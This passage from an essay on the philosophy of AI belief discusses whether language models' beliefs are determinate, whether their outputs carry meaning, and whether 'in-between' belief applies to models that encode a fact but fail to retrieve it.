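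Even perfectly stable behaviour might not settle what a model believes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference paper, revives an argument from W. V. O. Quine and Davidson that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even if we assume the agent is rational. This is a problem for what Chalmers calls "thought logging", which would turn a system's internal processes into a record of its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. If several records fit equally well, the one we get depends on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find strict constraints that leave only one interpretation.

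The Oasis case is a small example, since interpreters can explain the reverse failure either as poor access to one proposition or as the lack of a second one. The model might also know the answer is Oasis but prefer to name The Stone Roses. Asking about other clubs could help rule out that preference, but it wouldn't settle whether to count one proposition or two.

If beliefs are indeterminate, two people with the same purpose and the same evidence can reach incompatible interpretations, and there may be no fact about which of them is right. This disagreement is deeper than the one between the user and the auditor, who give different verdicts because they want to know different things. The indeterminacy matters less in practice, since interpretations that fit all possible behaviour equally well also predict the same answers. Quine and Davidson's arguments apply to people too, and we still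 say what other people believe.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

Some philosophers think a model's replies are neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else. If an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the sentence about the bat, the trail would have no meaning.

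Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack the necessary intentions. Models process tokens that often don't correspond to words, and they are trained only to predict those tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport.

That last claim is true only at the start of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the model updates a word's vector using the words that came before it, so "bat" can end up with one vector after a remark about caves and another after one about cricket. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also warn against assuming that, because models' training began with predicting tokens, that is all they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that vectors are open to many interpretations, but someone could say the same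 about the activity of nerve cells.

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that if referring to something requires intentions, they are very undemanding. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a model might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that belonging to a community of speakers doesn't by itself settle which kind of bat someone is talking about.

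They accept that people can learn from a model's outputs. In their view, readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. If they are right, the access table is still useful. The fan still gets to the right club, the developer still has to improve recall, and the auditor still has to report an address the model can output. But we could no longer say the model is mistaken about the Boardwalk, because "The Stone Roses" would be a string of letters rather than a false claim.

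With a less demanding notion of belief, we can still say that a model is mistaken. Millière and Buckner describe Chalmers's generalized attitudes as a middle path because these attitudes leave out specific features of human belief and desire. In this sense, a model could be mistaken if the state that guides its answer represents the wrong band. This is enough for evaluators who want to compare what a model represents with the facts. But even a thermostat can have such attitudes, so they don't show that the model understands anything in the way people do.

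### Neither yes nor no

Even on this thinner notion, some cases don't fit either "believes" or "doesn't believe". In an example from Schwitzgebel that Elga and Rayo discuss, Juliet has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that people of all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions and her judgements of job applicants are systematically racist. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between belief and argues that we can't reduce it to familiar categories such as belief or disbelief.

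The same label could fit the invented model. It names the wrong band as confidently as it names the right club, so it isn't simply unsure.

In-between cases wouldn't be rare. For about 34% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had encoded the fact but failed at least one of the four ordinary questions about it when answering without thinking. It may have failed only a reverse question about some of these facts, and may have needed the beginning of the Wikipedia article to produce others at all.

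Calling a case "in between" also leaves out which situations produce which answer, as does saying that both of Elga and Rayo's witnesses have contradictory beliefs. So an evaluator who uses the label should also report when the model succeeds and when it fails.

An in-between belief doesn't necessarily mean in-between knowledge. Like Radford, Lewis thought a student could know an answer without believing it. On his account, the model could fully know where Oasis started even if it only half believed the answer. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief can't say that, and would probably have to treat the knowledge as in between too.
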